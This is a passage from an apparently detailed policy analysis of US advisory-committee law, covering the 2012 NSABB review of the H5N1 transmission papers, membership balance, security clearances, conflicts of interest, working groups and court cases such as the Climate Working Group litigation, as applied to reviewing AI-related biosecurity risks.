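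| Value for tracking the virus | Knowing the mutations might improve monitoring in animals and people, and help with decisions about vaccines | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
| International cooperation | Withholding the results could damage partnerships that countries need to prepare for a pandemic | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of sharing these data would probably not be fully realized soon |

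The first row is a disagreement about a fact. Both groups had heard Fouchier's clarification but drew different conclusions from it. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity center at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and was not on the board, told the senators that it did not reassure him because the wild virus also killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into their airways. He therefore saw no evidence that the engineered virus would be milder in people. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, made a similar point to Nature. The experiments had used relatively few ferrets, and Keim said that even the 12 members in the majority were uneasy about the uncertainty.

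The majority approved Fouchier's paper subject to a number of scientific clarifications. They also advised against adding any information that would help someone make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread between mammals through the air. The majority and the minority both wanted the government to create a secure way to share sensitive results, and the board wrote that the need for one had "never been more apparent".

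On April 20, Collins announced that he and the Health Secretary agreed with the advice. The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's paper separately because he worked in the Netherlands, and even a unanimous American decision would not have settled the matter there.

### Osterholm's letter and Patterson's reply

Osterholm had voted for publishing Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. On April 12 he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official who managed the board, and copied the other members. The letter leaked to the news staffs of Science and Nature within a day. The fullest summary is CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm directed the research center that publishes CIDRAP News, but the reporters disclosed this connection and learned of the letter from Science's website.

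His main charge was that NIH had planned an agenda and list of speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in carefully comparing risks and benefits, though he wrote that he was not suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. Nobody doing frontline work to monitor and control H5N1 had spoken, even though better monitoring was one of the main arguments for publication.

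Osterholm, who had worked on biosecurity with the Health Department for about 20 years, called the intelligence briefing one of the most "incomplete and, dare I say, useless" he had attended. He complained that the briefers had not considered irresponsible scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories, or extremists who might attack farm animals. The briefers may therefore have answered a narrower question than the board faced. If they considered only known terrorist groups, for example, they could have been right about those groups and still missed much of the danger.

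Patterson replied point by point on April 25. NIH at first refused to give her letter to journalists but released it after sharing it with Congress, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies*. She wrote that NIH had been very interested in the board's advice but that there was "no 'right answer'" toward which it had tried to steer the members. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) gives her other answers:

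- NIH had sent the members a draft agenda on March 21, and she could find no comments on it from Osterholm.
- An official from the Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented expertise on monitoring and controlling the virus.
- The board's own members were experts whom the government had chosen for their ability to give impartial advice, and they had discussed at length how easily someone could misuse the papers.
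- She could not discuss the details of the briefing, but the briefers came from several agencies, and many members had told her that it was "thorough and helpful".

The two letters conflict on a matter of fact. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that Osterholm said he had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite. Patterson wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him. Emails could presumably show who was right, but the public had only the two letters.

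Keim's testimony supports part of Osterholm's complaint. He agreed that the witness list was biased, because the main speakers were the two scientists who wanted to publish and a third who collaborated with them. He did not think this had distorted the result, because scientists routinely question colleagues who have a stake in their own findings. This is a reasonable answer about Fouchier and Kawaoka, but it does not apply to the briefing, where the members could not see the data. Patterson's reply about the briefing is also weak, because the members' satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy when they had no way to check.

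Two other dissenters shared some of Osterholm's concerns. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, said he had raised "very valid points". Relman thought the process was unbalanced and had not given him enough time to assess new data that other scientists had not yet reviewed.

### What became public

The secrecy protected the methods fairly well. More than 40 members and advisers took part in the first review, WHO showed the papers to its invited experts in Geneva, and dozens of officials attended the March meeting. None of the accounts reports that either manuscript leaked. If the board had discussed the methods in an open session in 2011, they would have become public before the government could decide whether to withhold them.

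The details stayed out of print until the government agreed to release them. Kawaoka's paper appeared online on May 2, according to Patterson's slides, *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012). Fouchier's followed in June in a special issue of *Science* that anyone could read without a subscription, as the blog emptywheel (2012) noted. Readers with the right training could then judge whether the majority or the minority had understood Fouchier's virus better, though the advice had already served its purpose.

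In an internal letter complaining about how the meeting was run, Osterholm disclosed that Fouchier had told the board about a further, unpublished result, which Osterholm expected to raise the same problems. The board's official findings did not mention the result, but news reports repeated Osterholm's description of it, making the letter a minor information hazard. Anyone who writes a memo about a closed session has to consider this risk, even if the memo is mainly about who spoke and for how long.

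Official disclosure was slower and came in stages. NIH's press statement on the NSABB meeting, dated March 30, confirmed that the board had met but gave no result. A separate one-page statement from NSABB (2012) gave both votes and the majority's two main reasons, but not the minority's. The dissenters' arguments appeared in the full findings, which Collins released in mid-April, after the leak. None of these documents listed individual votes. Osterholm, Relman and a few others revealed theirs, while Keim declined to.

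By the end of April, an outsider could learn a good deal about who had advised the government and why, but the evidence was harder to get. Unpublished data on the wild virus had helped persuade the majority that publication would be useful, but the findings described the data only in general terms. Nobody outside the closed meeting could compare the intelligence officers' conclusions with Osterholm's criticism of them.

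The board's published reasons also appear to be incomplete. In its findings, the board mentioned the classified briefing as something members had to take into account. But the majority based its explanation of why misuse was unlikely on the contents of the papers, and did not mention the intelligence officers' view that full publication would add little risk. The public learned of that view, and of how much it had influenced the members, only because a Senate committee held an open hearing and Keim was willing to outline the briefing.

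## Balanced membership, security clearances and conflicts of interest

Osterholm's 2012 complaint that NIH had invited one-sided speakers would have been a weak basis for a lawsuit, because FACA's balance rule applies to a committee's members, not its speakers. Balance among members matters more in a closed session, since outsiders cannot listen and point out what the members have missed. But secrecy can also exclude any members who lack a security clearance.

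### What "fairly balanced" means

Under 5 U.S.C. 1004, a law that creates an advisory committee must require its membership to be "fairly balanced" in "the points of view represented" and "the functions to be performed". Officials who create committees must follow the same guideline where it applies. The two requirements can conflict. Ten virologists may have the skills to judge a virus experiment but share an interest in being allowed to do such experiments. Replacing half of them with lawyers and hospital managers would broaden the views but leave fewer people who could understand the methods.

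Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that when Congress creates a committee itself, it largely settles the balance of members in the statute. Congress created 58% of the committees they counted in 2023. Its requirements can be very specific. For example, the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines must have nine appointed members, including two legal representatives of children injured or killed by a vaccine, a lawyer who represents such families and a lawyer who represents vaccine manufacturers.

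The biosecurity board's statute is much looser. It requires voting members with expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, plus any other fields the Health Secretary considers appropriate, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §283r*, a copy of the section with a summary. Because the list specifies fields of knowledge rather than interests, the Secretary could fill every seat with people who favor tighter control of research, or with people who oppose it, and still cover all five.

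GSA's regulations add little beyond advising that committees needing technical expertise include people with relevant qualifications and experience. GSA used to require a written "membership balance plan" for committees that agencies set up by choice, and recommended one for statutory committees like the board. It dropped the requirement in December 2025.

### How far courts will enforce balance

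Judges have disagreed for decades about whether they can enforce such a vague rule. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer advocates complained that a federal committee on food safety lacked members who spoke for consumers. The three D.C. Circuit judges each wrote separately. Judge Laurence Silberman thought the relevant points of view were "virtually infinite", so choosing among them was a political judgment that courts should not make. Judges Harry Edwards and Daniel Friedman thought courts could decide the question, but Friedman found this committee balanced enough, so the advocates lost.

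The decision gave lower courts little help. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS*, a 1992 ruling on a Food and Drug Administration committee, a federal trial judge in Washington called the D.C. Circuit's decisions on balanced membership a "legal quagmire".

Whether a court will review a committee's balance depends largely on whether some document other than FACA defines balance. Smith (2008), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, rejected a claim by public health groups that wanted a seat on industry trade committees. Judge Smith found no usable standard for balance in FACA or the trade law, though he left open whether courts could review balance in other circumstances. He distinguished a 2004 case in which the Tenth Circuit had reviewed the balance of federal land management councils, because detailed regulations prescribed those councils' composition.

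The Fifth Circuit was more willing to intervene in a 1999 case about scientists who reviewed the plan for a government study of diesel exhaust in mines. A mining group feared that a flawed study would justify unnecessarily strict rules. The court held that judges could review both the members' expertise and their points of view, but Smith thought the court had barely explained why.

A committee's purpose can also justify a narrow membership. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit upheld a panel of business leaders whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in federal programs. The court rejected an anti-hunger group's objection to the panel's membership because the President wanted advice on managing large organizations and the members had that experience. By the same reasoning, NIH could more easily defend a board dominated by laboratory scientists if the board considered only whether a method would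 work. Considering whether someone should publish the method calls for a broader membership, because that question goes beyond technical matters.

The most important recent case involves another Health Department advisory committee, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members and chose replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had not complied with the balance requirement and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken.

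The committee's charter called for expertise in vaccines or immunization, so Judge Murphy could check the appointees' qualifications against it. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. A judge can more easily check whether members have the expertise a charter calls for than decide how many skeptics a committee needs.

The First Circuit may overturn the remedy. At a hearing on October 6, 2026, its chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. Raymond reported that the committee had not met since March and had canceled two meetings. A successful challenge to the biosecurity board's membership could likewise leave the government with no board to consult, possibly when it needed advice quickly.

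### Who can hear a classified briefing

Under Executive Order 13526, board members can see classified information only if they have a favorable decision on eligibility (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information. Applicants answer a long questionnaire on subjects such as foreign contacts, debts and drug use, and investigators check the answers. A 1995 executive order generally limits clearances to US citizens, although an agency can give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access. Getting a clearance can take months, so NIH would have to start the process long before it announced a meeting.

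The board's charter does not require members to hold security clearances. On a board of 15, for example, nine members might be cleared, mostly through careers in defense or government laboratories, while the other six are university biologists. The Secretary may have appointed a balanced group, but only the nine can hear a classified intelligence assessment. Those nine may know a lot about weapons programs but less about how often the kind of experiment under review fails.

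NIH could let the nine cleared members deliberate and vote alone, but that would discard the balance the Secretary had struck. It could let all 15 vote after the uncleared members read an unclassified summary, but those six would be relying on their colleagues' account of evidence they had not seen. A lawsuit would probably not help, because section 1004 concerns a committee's membership, not who attends its meetings. An outsider could at least find out who had missed the briefing from the minutes, which must list the people present.

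Clearing every member on appointment is the better solution, but it has drawbacks. Someone who sees classified information has a lasting duty to keep it secret, and may have to let the government review later writing on the subject. Scientists who dislike secrecy might refuse clearance, and the board would lose the people most likely to question secrecy. Clearances also come in levels, so even a fully cleared board may have to accept some conclusions without being able to check them, as the members did in 2012.

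### Screening for conflicts of interest

The board's voting members are special government employees, who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365. They must give their own best judgment, free from conflicts of interest. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that members file financial disclosure statements with the agency and, where necessary, negotiate how to handle a conflict. Members can generally keep their outside jobs. The board also discusses conflicts of interest at its meetings. For example, its virtual meeting on February 28, 2022, opened with conflict-of-interest disclosures, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2022).

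The main conflict-of-interest restriction is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars government employees, including special government employees, from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or employer. The ban does not cover broad policy questions that do not focus on an identifiable group. Federal ethics regulations also let advisory committee members discuss a matter if it affects their employer only as part of a class. This exemption does not cover shares in the employer, but another permits small holdings in publicly traded companies.

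The table applies these rules to an employee of an AI company who sits on the board.

| Question for the board | Employee without shares | Employee with a large shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| How should the government oversee biological research in general? | Can usually take part | Can usually take part |
| What biological tests should all developers of advanced AI models run? | Can usually take part | Needs a waiver |
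| How much does the employer's unreleased model help with a dangerous task? | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver |

The employee would be most useful on the last question. Before a company releases a model, few outsiders have had a chance to test it thoroughly. The people who know its weaknesses best usually work for the company, and AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. Outside testers may also depend on the company for contracts or access to its next model. Someone from a competitor would have the right skills, but the competitor could benefit from bad news about the model, and the company would be reluctant to reveal its secrets to a rival's employee.

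The official who appoints a committee member can waive the ban by reviewing the member's disclosure statement and certifying in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of the waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it. Members' disclosure statements are usually confidential. If a session is closed, an outsider might therefore learn that a member had a waiver but not how the member used it.

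Strict conflict rules can also upset a committee's balance. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. Critics argued that this would exclude many academic experts and give industry more influence. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), the First Circuit held that courts could review whether the policy violated the balance requirement. A blanket ban on anyone with ties to an AI company might leave the biosecurity board with members who had never tested an advanced model.

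Some committees avoid the problem by appointing "representatives", who openly speak for a group such as an industry and are not reviewed for conflicts of interest. NIH cannot do this for the board's voting seats, because the charter requires all voting members to serve as special government employees. It could instead invite company staff to brief the board and answer questions, without giving them a vote. The members would then need enough expertise to notice what the company had left out.

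### The board in September 2026

On September 1, 2026, NIH listed only five voting members of the board, although the charter allows up to 25. It also listed 11 nonvoting officials. There were fewer voting members than the six who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012. The chair, Rachel Levinson, directs national research initiatives at Arizona State University. The other four voting members are a biomedical engineer, an immunologist, a specialist in preparing hospitals for dangerous pathogens, and a safety manager at a biotechnology company.

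None of the five has a job title in computing or AI, or in ethics or national security, which the statute requires the membership to cover. Job titles are an imperfect guide to expertise, so this does not prove that the board falls short. But a challenger would have a more specific complaint than the consumer advocates had in 1989.

The charter lists 21 further fields from which members may come, including virology, plant health, intelligence and export controls, but not computing or AI. The list is open-ended, so the Secretary could appoint AI experts without amending the charter. He has good reason to, because the board's current assignment, given in 2024, is to advise on how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities and how to prevent misuse of models already in use. Section 1004 requires balance in light of a committee's functions, and five people without an AI specialist among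 them seem unlikely to perform this function well.

It is also unclear whether the board can lawfully meet. Its charter, filed on April 7, 2024, expires after two years unless the government renews it. On September 1, 2026, almost five months after the two years ended, the NIH page still showed the 2024 charter and no renewal. NIH announced that it was renewing the charter of another committee, the Fogarty International Center Advisory Board, on August 31. The lack of a similar announcement for the biosecurity board would prove little, because the rule cited in the Fogarty notice has traditionally applied to committees that agencies set up by choice. Copies of a renewed charter would have to go to GSA, the Library of Congress and the relevant committees of Congress, so any of them could confirm whether the charter was renewed.

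If the charter has lapsed, the board still exists because the statute requires it. But according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, GSA treats a statutory committee with a lapsed charter as "administratively inactive", and the committee cannot do any business until the government approves a new charter. In that case, NIH could not hold the October 20 meeting, open or closed.

The statute does not protect individual members either. In April 2026, less than two weeks before a scheduled meeting, the administration dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950. Zeitzer (2026), in *FASEB Issues Statement Commenting on Dismissal of National Science Board*, notes that the board's members had staggered six-year terms so that only a third would leave at a time.

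The biosecurity board could act with very few people if it had a valid charter. A quorum is a majority of the appointed members who are eligible to vote, so a full board needs 13, but a board with only five eligible members needs three. Nonvoting officials and members who step aside because of a conflict of interest do not count. If two of those five members stepped aside, two of the remaining three would be a quorum.

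The charter has no similar rule for members without clearances. If only two of the five were cleared, they could hear a classified briefing, but the board would be one member short of the quorum needed to vote in that session. NIH might try to treat the other three as recused, since the charter lists conflicts of interest as only one example of a reason for recusal, and two people could then adopt advice on behalf of the whole board.

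## Working groups and advice taken outside the law

If NIH cannot find an exemption for the afternoon of October 20, or the board cannot lawfully meet, officials still have several lawful ways to get an expert opinion on the scientist's slides without a public meeting. Some keep the discussion within the board's structure, and the full board must eventually take up the matter. Others avoid an advisory committee altogether, and the public may never learn that the discussion took place.

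### Working groups and private preparation

A working group, which the regulations call a subcommittee, prepares material for a full committee. Under the current rules in the eCFR, FACA generally does not apply to a working group that reports only to its parent committee and not directly to a federal official. NIH could therefore have three board members study the slides on October 6 without publishing a notice, citing an exemption or admitting the public. It could also add people from outside the board, such as a virologist and someone whose job is testing AI models. An agency that set up the parent committee by choice must justify such a mixed group in writing, but NIH would not have to because a statute requires the board.

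GSA's regulations once applied nearly all of FACA to working groups. When GSA (2001) dropped that rule, it explained that FACA covers groups that advise the government, whereas a working group normally advises only its parent committee. It relied on a 1983 case about task forces under President Reagan's panel of business leaders. The trial court held that FACA did not cover the task forces because they did staff work, gathering facts and drafting possible recommendations.

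The full committee must deliberate on the working group's advice. GSA warned that a committee may not "rubber-stamp" the advice, because the public would lose its chance to follow the discussion. If the board were going to adopt the advice "without further deliberations", or if the group advised an NIH official directly, the group's meetings would have to follow the same notice and open-meeting rules as the board's.

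This requirement is hard to meet when the evidence is dangerous. Suppose the working group concludes that two of the scientist's methods go well beyond published work and that the paper should omit them. On October 20 another member asks which methods, and why. Answering in open session would publicize the hazard, while closing the session would require an exemption, and any slides given to the full board would become committee records. If the group declines to answer, the other members have to accept its view on trust, as the board did with the intelligence briefing in 2012, and a critic could fairly call their vote a rubber stamp.

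The board could hold part of its deliberation in public by debating how to respond to the working group's findings, but not the evidence behind them. The group might report that the methods are not public and would save a trained person a lot of time. In open session, the members could then discuss whether omitting the methods is a proportionate response, who should receive the full version, and what NIH should do if the scientist refuses. This would be real deliberation about the recommendation, but the regulations do not define how much is enough, so a court might have to decide whether it would suffice.

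NIH would also have to be careful not to act on the group's conclusions before the board had considered them, because the group would then in effect be advising the agency directly. The Designated Federal Officer must attend every working group meeting, so at least one official hears the conclusions before the board does. Papers that never reach the board are probably not committee records under section 1009(b), but any copies in NIH's files are still subject to FOIA.

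The regulations also let members of the full board meet privately for "preparatory work", which means gathering information, doing research or analyzing facts before they deliberate. The notice, open-meeting and minutes rules do not apply to these meetings. All the members could watch the scientist's presentation on October 19 and ask questions, such as whether a graduate student could repeat the experiment, but they could not discuss what to recommend. Arguing from the answer that the board should oppose publication would have been deliberation. The board's private emails and calls in the fall of 2011 ended in a recommendation, so they went well beyond preparation.

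Private preparation has two other weaknesses when the subject is hazardous. The rule describes it as preparation for deliberation "in a public meeting", so it may not cover a briefing before a closed session. The slides could also become committee records whether the whole board saw them on October 19 or October 20.

### The board's working groups, 2014 to 2023

The board has used working groups mainly to draft policy. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked the board how to weigh the experiments' risks and benefits. Working groups drafted both of the board's answers, a framework for the risk assessment in May 2015 and recommendations on oversight in May 2016. The board discussed the drafts in open meetings before approving them.

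The next assignment began in January 2020, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022), officials relaunched and expanded it at a 67-minute virtual meeting on February 28, 2022. The board planned one working group on research with enhanced pandemic pathogens and another on dual-use research, along with listening sessions for scientists, institutions and the public. All 16 members could join either group or both. The regulations don't limit how many members may join a working group. If most of a committee joins one, the later public debate may only repeat a discussion the members have already had.

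The board debated the resulting draft in an open meeting on January 27, 2023, and issued the final report that March. Neither assignment tested whether a working group could handle a specific hazard. At the 2022 meeting, the biologist Pamela Silver asked whether the board would review how agencies had approved particular grants. The chair, Gerald Parker, replied that the board would look at policies as a whole. Members can explain in public why a policy's definition is too narrow or its review process too slow without describing a dangerous method.

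### Which groups count as advisory committees

When NIH holds discussions outside the board, it must ask whether the people it consults form a separate advisory committee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that the agency head or the courts usually decide this if no statute settles it. In practice the agency decides first, and a court reviews its decision only if someone learns of the group and sues.

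*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) sets the test for whether FACA covers groups that the government did not create. The Justice Department had used a bar association committee's ratings of judges, but the Supreme Court held that this did not bring the committee under FACA, because it was private and the government did not control it. In a 1994 case about the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the D.C. Circuit summarized the test as "something along the lines of actual management or control". In its 2001 preamble, GSA corrected a draft that had said "management and control", because either one is enough. NIH could therefore ask a scientific society for its views on the slides, but FACA would probably apply if NIH ran the society's panel.

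*Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993) deals with groups the government assembles itself. President Clinton had created a task force of senior officials on health care reform, chaired by First Lady Hillary Clinton. Under it was a working group of about 300 federal employees, some 40 temporary special government employees and an unknown number of consultants. The D.C. Circuit decided that the First Lady counted as a government officer under the open-meeting law, so the task force was made up entirely of federal officials and therefore exempt.

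That decision made it harder to argue that the working group was exempt from FACA. Because the task force was part of the government, outside advice reached the government through the working group, which therefore could not be treated as merely the staff of an advisory committee. The court sent the question back for more fact-finding. It explained that FACA applies only to a group that has, in large measure, "an organized structure, a fixed membership, and a specific purpose", and whose members give advice as a group rather than as individuals. NIH therefore could not avoid FACA by placing a committee of officials above a panel of outside biologists.

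### National Academies studies

Academy committees have their own rules because the meaning of "utilized" in FACA was uncertain. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit applied FACA to an Academy committee that had revised a guide on the care of laboratory animals. The Academy objected that government control would threaten its independence, and in December 1997 Congress exempted its committees from all of FACA except a new section, now 5 U.S.C. 1014. Under that section, an agency may use a committee's advice only if the agency did not manage or control the committee and the Academy certifies that it substantially followed the section's procedures.

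Under those procedures, the Academy publishes the names and short biographies of the people it plans to appoint and invites comments. It must aim for a balanced committee, avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose any it cannot avoid. The public may attend sessions where the committee gathers data from outsiders. The members then deliberate in private and write a report, which the Academy publishes with the names of the principal outside reviewers. The Academy also releases a brief summary of each private meeting, listing the attendees and topics discussed.

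Experts on an Academy committee can deliberate privately without an exemption, a protection that Congress deliberately left out of the Sunshine Act in 1976. If committee members combined published papers and found a faster route to a dangerous pathogen, they could discuss it in detail and keep it out of the report. FOIA does not normally cover the Academy's own files, because the Academy is a private organization.

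But if the scientist presented the October 20 slides to an Academy committee, the session and the slides would normally be open to the public. The Academy could close the session or withhold the slides only if disclosure would reveal matters that FOIA exempts, and dangerous methods from university research may fit none of the nine exemptions. The same test applies to the final report, although the committee can leave a method out of the text.

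*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which the National Academies published in March 2025, came from this process. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Defense Secretary to commission a study of how AI could increase biological risks. The committee heard outside speakers and deliberated in private. Its report covers broad types of task, such as designing a toxin or a virus, without giving laboratory instructions. The report came out 17 months after the order. By then, President Trump had revoked the order and companies had released several new generations of models. An Academy study suits a question about policy or the general state of the science better than one about a model that a company plans to release next month.

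### Individual experts, federal panels and contractors

If NIH needs an answer within days, it can consult experts one at a time. The regulations exclude meetings at which officials seek "individual rather than consensus advice". This exclusion also covers meetings with small groups of experts, provided the groups do not meet regularly or make collective recommendations. NIH could send the slides to six virologists, ask each how easily someone could repeat the work, and draw its own conclusion. The public would get no notice or minutes. It could request NIH's records, but courts have often let agencies withhold a consultant's advice under FOIA's exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation.

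The six experts would have less chance to correct one another, which is much of the reason for convening a panel. NIH would also choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers, and FACA's balance rule would not apply. If NIH then put the six on a weekly call and asked them to agree on a rating, the group would have a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and would be giving collective advice.

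A panel of federal employees can deliberate and reach a joint conclusion without following FACA. In 2005, in the litigation over Vice President Cheney's energy group, the full D.C. Circuit held that outsiders may attend such a panel's meetings and speak, as long as none has a vote or a veto. NIH could draw voting members for such a panel from its own laboratories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Army and the FBI. Most scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories could not vote, because they work for the contractors that run the laboratories and not for the government.

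Under a framework adopted in 2017, the Health Department used a panel of officials to review certain proposed experiments on enhanced pandemic pathogens before it decided whether to fund them. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby objected in the *Washington Post* that the government had approved new experiments by the two H5N1 laboratories without explaining why. NSABB recorded that in January 2020 officials asked the board to recommend how to balance security and public transparency in this area. The panel could keep the details of a proposal confidential, but outsiders could not tell whether its judgments were sound.

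An agency can also pay a contractor to study a hazard. During the board's work on risky virus experiments, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, whose published risk-benefit analysis ran to more than 1,000 pages. If a contractor assembles its own expert panel, FACA may not apply. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit considered a panel on food ingredients that a scientific federation had assembled under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The court ruled that the panel was not an advisory committee because the federation had chosen the members and run the panel.

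The more NIH supervises the panel, for instance to make sure that members handle the slides safely, the easier it becomes to argue that NIH manages or controls the group. NIH can reduce that risk by writing security rules into the contract and letting the firm choose the experts and draw the conclusions. FOIA usually does not cover papers that stay with a contractor, but it does cover the report and any drafts that NIH receives.

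### Intelligence and homeland security committees

Some officials can convene a committee of outsiders and ask for its collective advice without having to follow FACA. FACA exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees, and it exempts those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the Director determines that national security prevents them from complying. Biologists with security clearances on such a committee could compare the October 20 methods with secret reporting on foreign weapons programs, and FACA would not require the government to disclose that the committee existed.

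An intelligence committee's advice would mainly help officials who could read it. NIH could use it to decide whether to fund more of the scientist's work, but could not show the reasons to a journal editor who lacked a clearance. If officials gave the board a summary, the members would again be in the position Keim described after the 2012 briefing.

The Homeland Security Secretary has a more public version of the same power. Under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, at 6 U.S.C. 451, the Secretary may create an advisory committee and exempt it from FACA, but must announce its purpose and membership in the Federal Register. From 2006 until March 2025, the department used this exemption for a council in which officials and companies discussed threats to electricity, water and other infrastructure. A similar committee on biological threats could meet privately, while outsiders could check its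 published membership for obvious bias. The exemption covers only FACA, so the department would still need a FOIA exemption to withhold committee papers held in its files.

The Health Secretary has no comparable general power, though Congress could grant one. Stuessy and Marchsteiner cite statutory exemptions for a committee on North Pacific fisheries and a partnership against health care fraud, so an exemption for discussing dangerous biological methods would not be unusual.

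### Testing agreements with AI companies

The government can get evidence about an unreleased AI model directly from its developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

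Under such an agreement, the company provides access and technical information, and government staff run tests and share their findings with the company. FACA does not apply when federal employees do the testing and discuss the results with one company at a time, because no group of outsiders is giving the government collective advice. FOIA's exemption 4 or classification may protect the details from disclosure.

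The public sees only what the center and the company choose to publish. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with the models' scores on a public set of biology research questions. The reports showed that testers can publish a general measure of ability without describing a route to harm, though readers could not tell what the testers had left out.

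The arrangement depends on companies' cooperation and does not provide independent advice on what to do about a bad result. If the center regularly convened the same five companies to recommend a common danger threshold, the group could count as an advisory committee, and its membership would be hard to call balanced because all of its members would be developers. The center can share its findings with NIH, which is another agency. But if NIH gave the full test report to the biosecurity board, the report would become a committee record, so NIH would do better to ask the center for a version it could safely release.

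### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the Department of Energy wrongly treated a climate science group as exempt from the open-meeting law. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who doubted mainstream views of climate change and asked them for a report on climate science. The department created the group in March and sent its work to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The public learned of the group on July 29, when the department released the report and the EPA cited it in a proposal to repeal the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

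The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on August 12. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies* (2026), Wright disbanded the group the day before the government's response was due, and the government then argued that the claims against the group were moot. Its only other defense of the group was that Wright had assembled it "to exchange facts or information with a Federal official", a purpose the regulations exclude from FACA.

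Judge William Young (2025) rejected that defense in an *Order* of September 17. He contrasted the group with a 1970s White House program that invited entirely new people every two weeks to exchange views with officials. Wright's five researchers had a defined membership and a single task. They revised their draft after department staff commented on it, but this did not make their independent report an exchange of information. They also did not count as staff of an advisory committee, as the task forces in the 1983 case had, because Wright had invited them himself.

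The government had also presented the report as a review of the scientific literature. Young replied that this "borders on sophistry", because the report ended with a call for an approach to climate policy that weighed the risks and benefits of carbon dioxide. The judge cited an earlier case in which a group had to follow FACA for an ecological assessment even though the Forest Service had expressly asked it not to make recommendations. NIH should therefore be wary of assuming that a panel falls outside FACA because it will only describe how dangerous an experiment is. Young's ruling does not bind other judges, but officials commission hazard assessments to act on them, much as the Forest Service did with its ecological assessment.

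In December the government told Young that it was no longer contesting the merits of the FACA case against the Energy Department, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. The judge ordered the department to hand over the group's records within two weeks. They showed that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). They also included an April 2025 email in which an Energy Department official told the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding. The email, quoted in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), undercuts the idea that Wright had merely wanted a conversation, though the Fund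 was a party to the case.

The department tried to withhold some of the records under FOIA. In January 2026 Young ordered it to release part of what it had withheld as internal deliberation, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Two days later, a further *Order* (Young, 2026) required the department to name the federal employees who had reviewed the draft, although officials had promised them anonymity. The case for disclosure was stronger because the public had been unable to watch the group at work. The government had also offered no evidence that anyone would harm the reviewers, which an agency would need if it wanted to keep biosecurity reviewers anonymous for their safety.

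On January 30 the judge declared that the department had broken the law, including the rules on open meetings and fair balance. The judge also declared that the department had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs by disclosing the records. For a secret panel on a dangerous pathogen, disclosure could itself do harm, because members' emails and drafts might contain the methods that NIH had hoped to protect. A judge could let NIH withhold them only under a FOIA exemption. NIH could have kept such details out of the documents if it had planned for FACA from the start.

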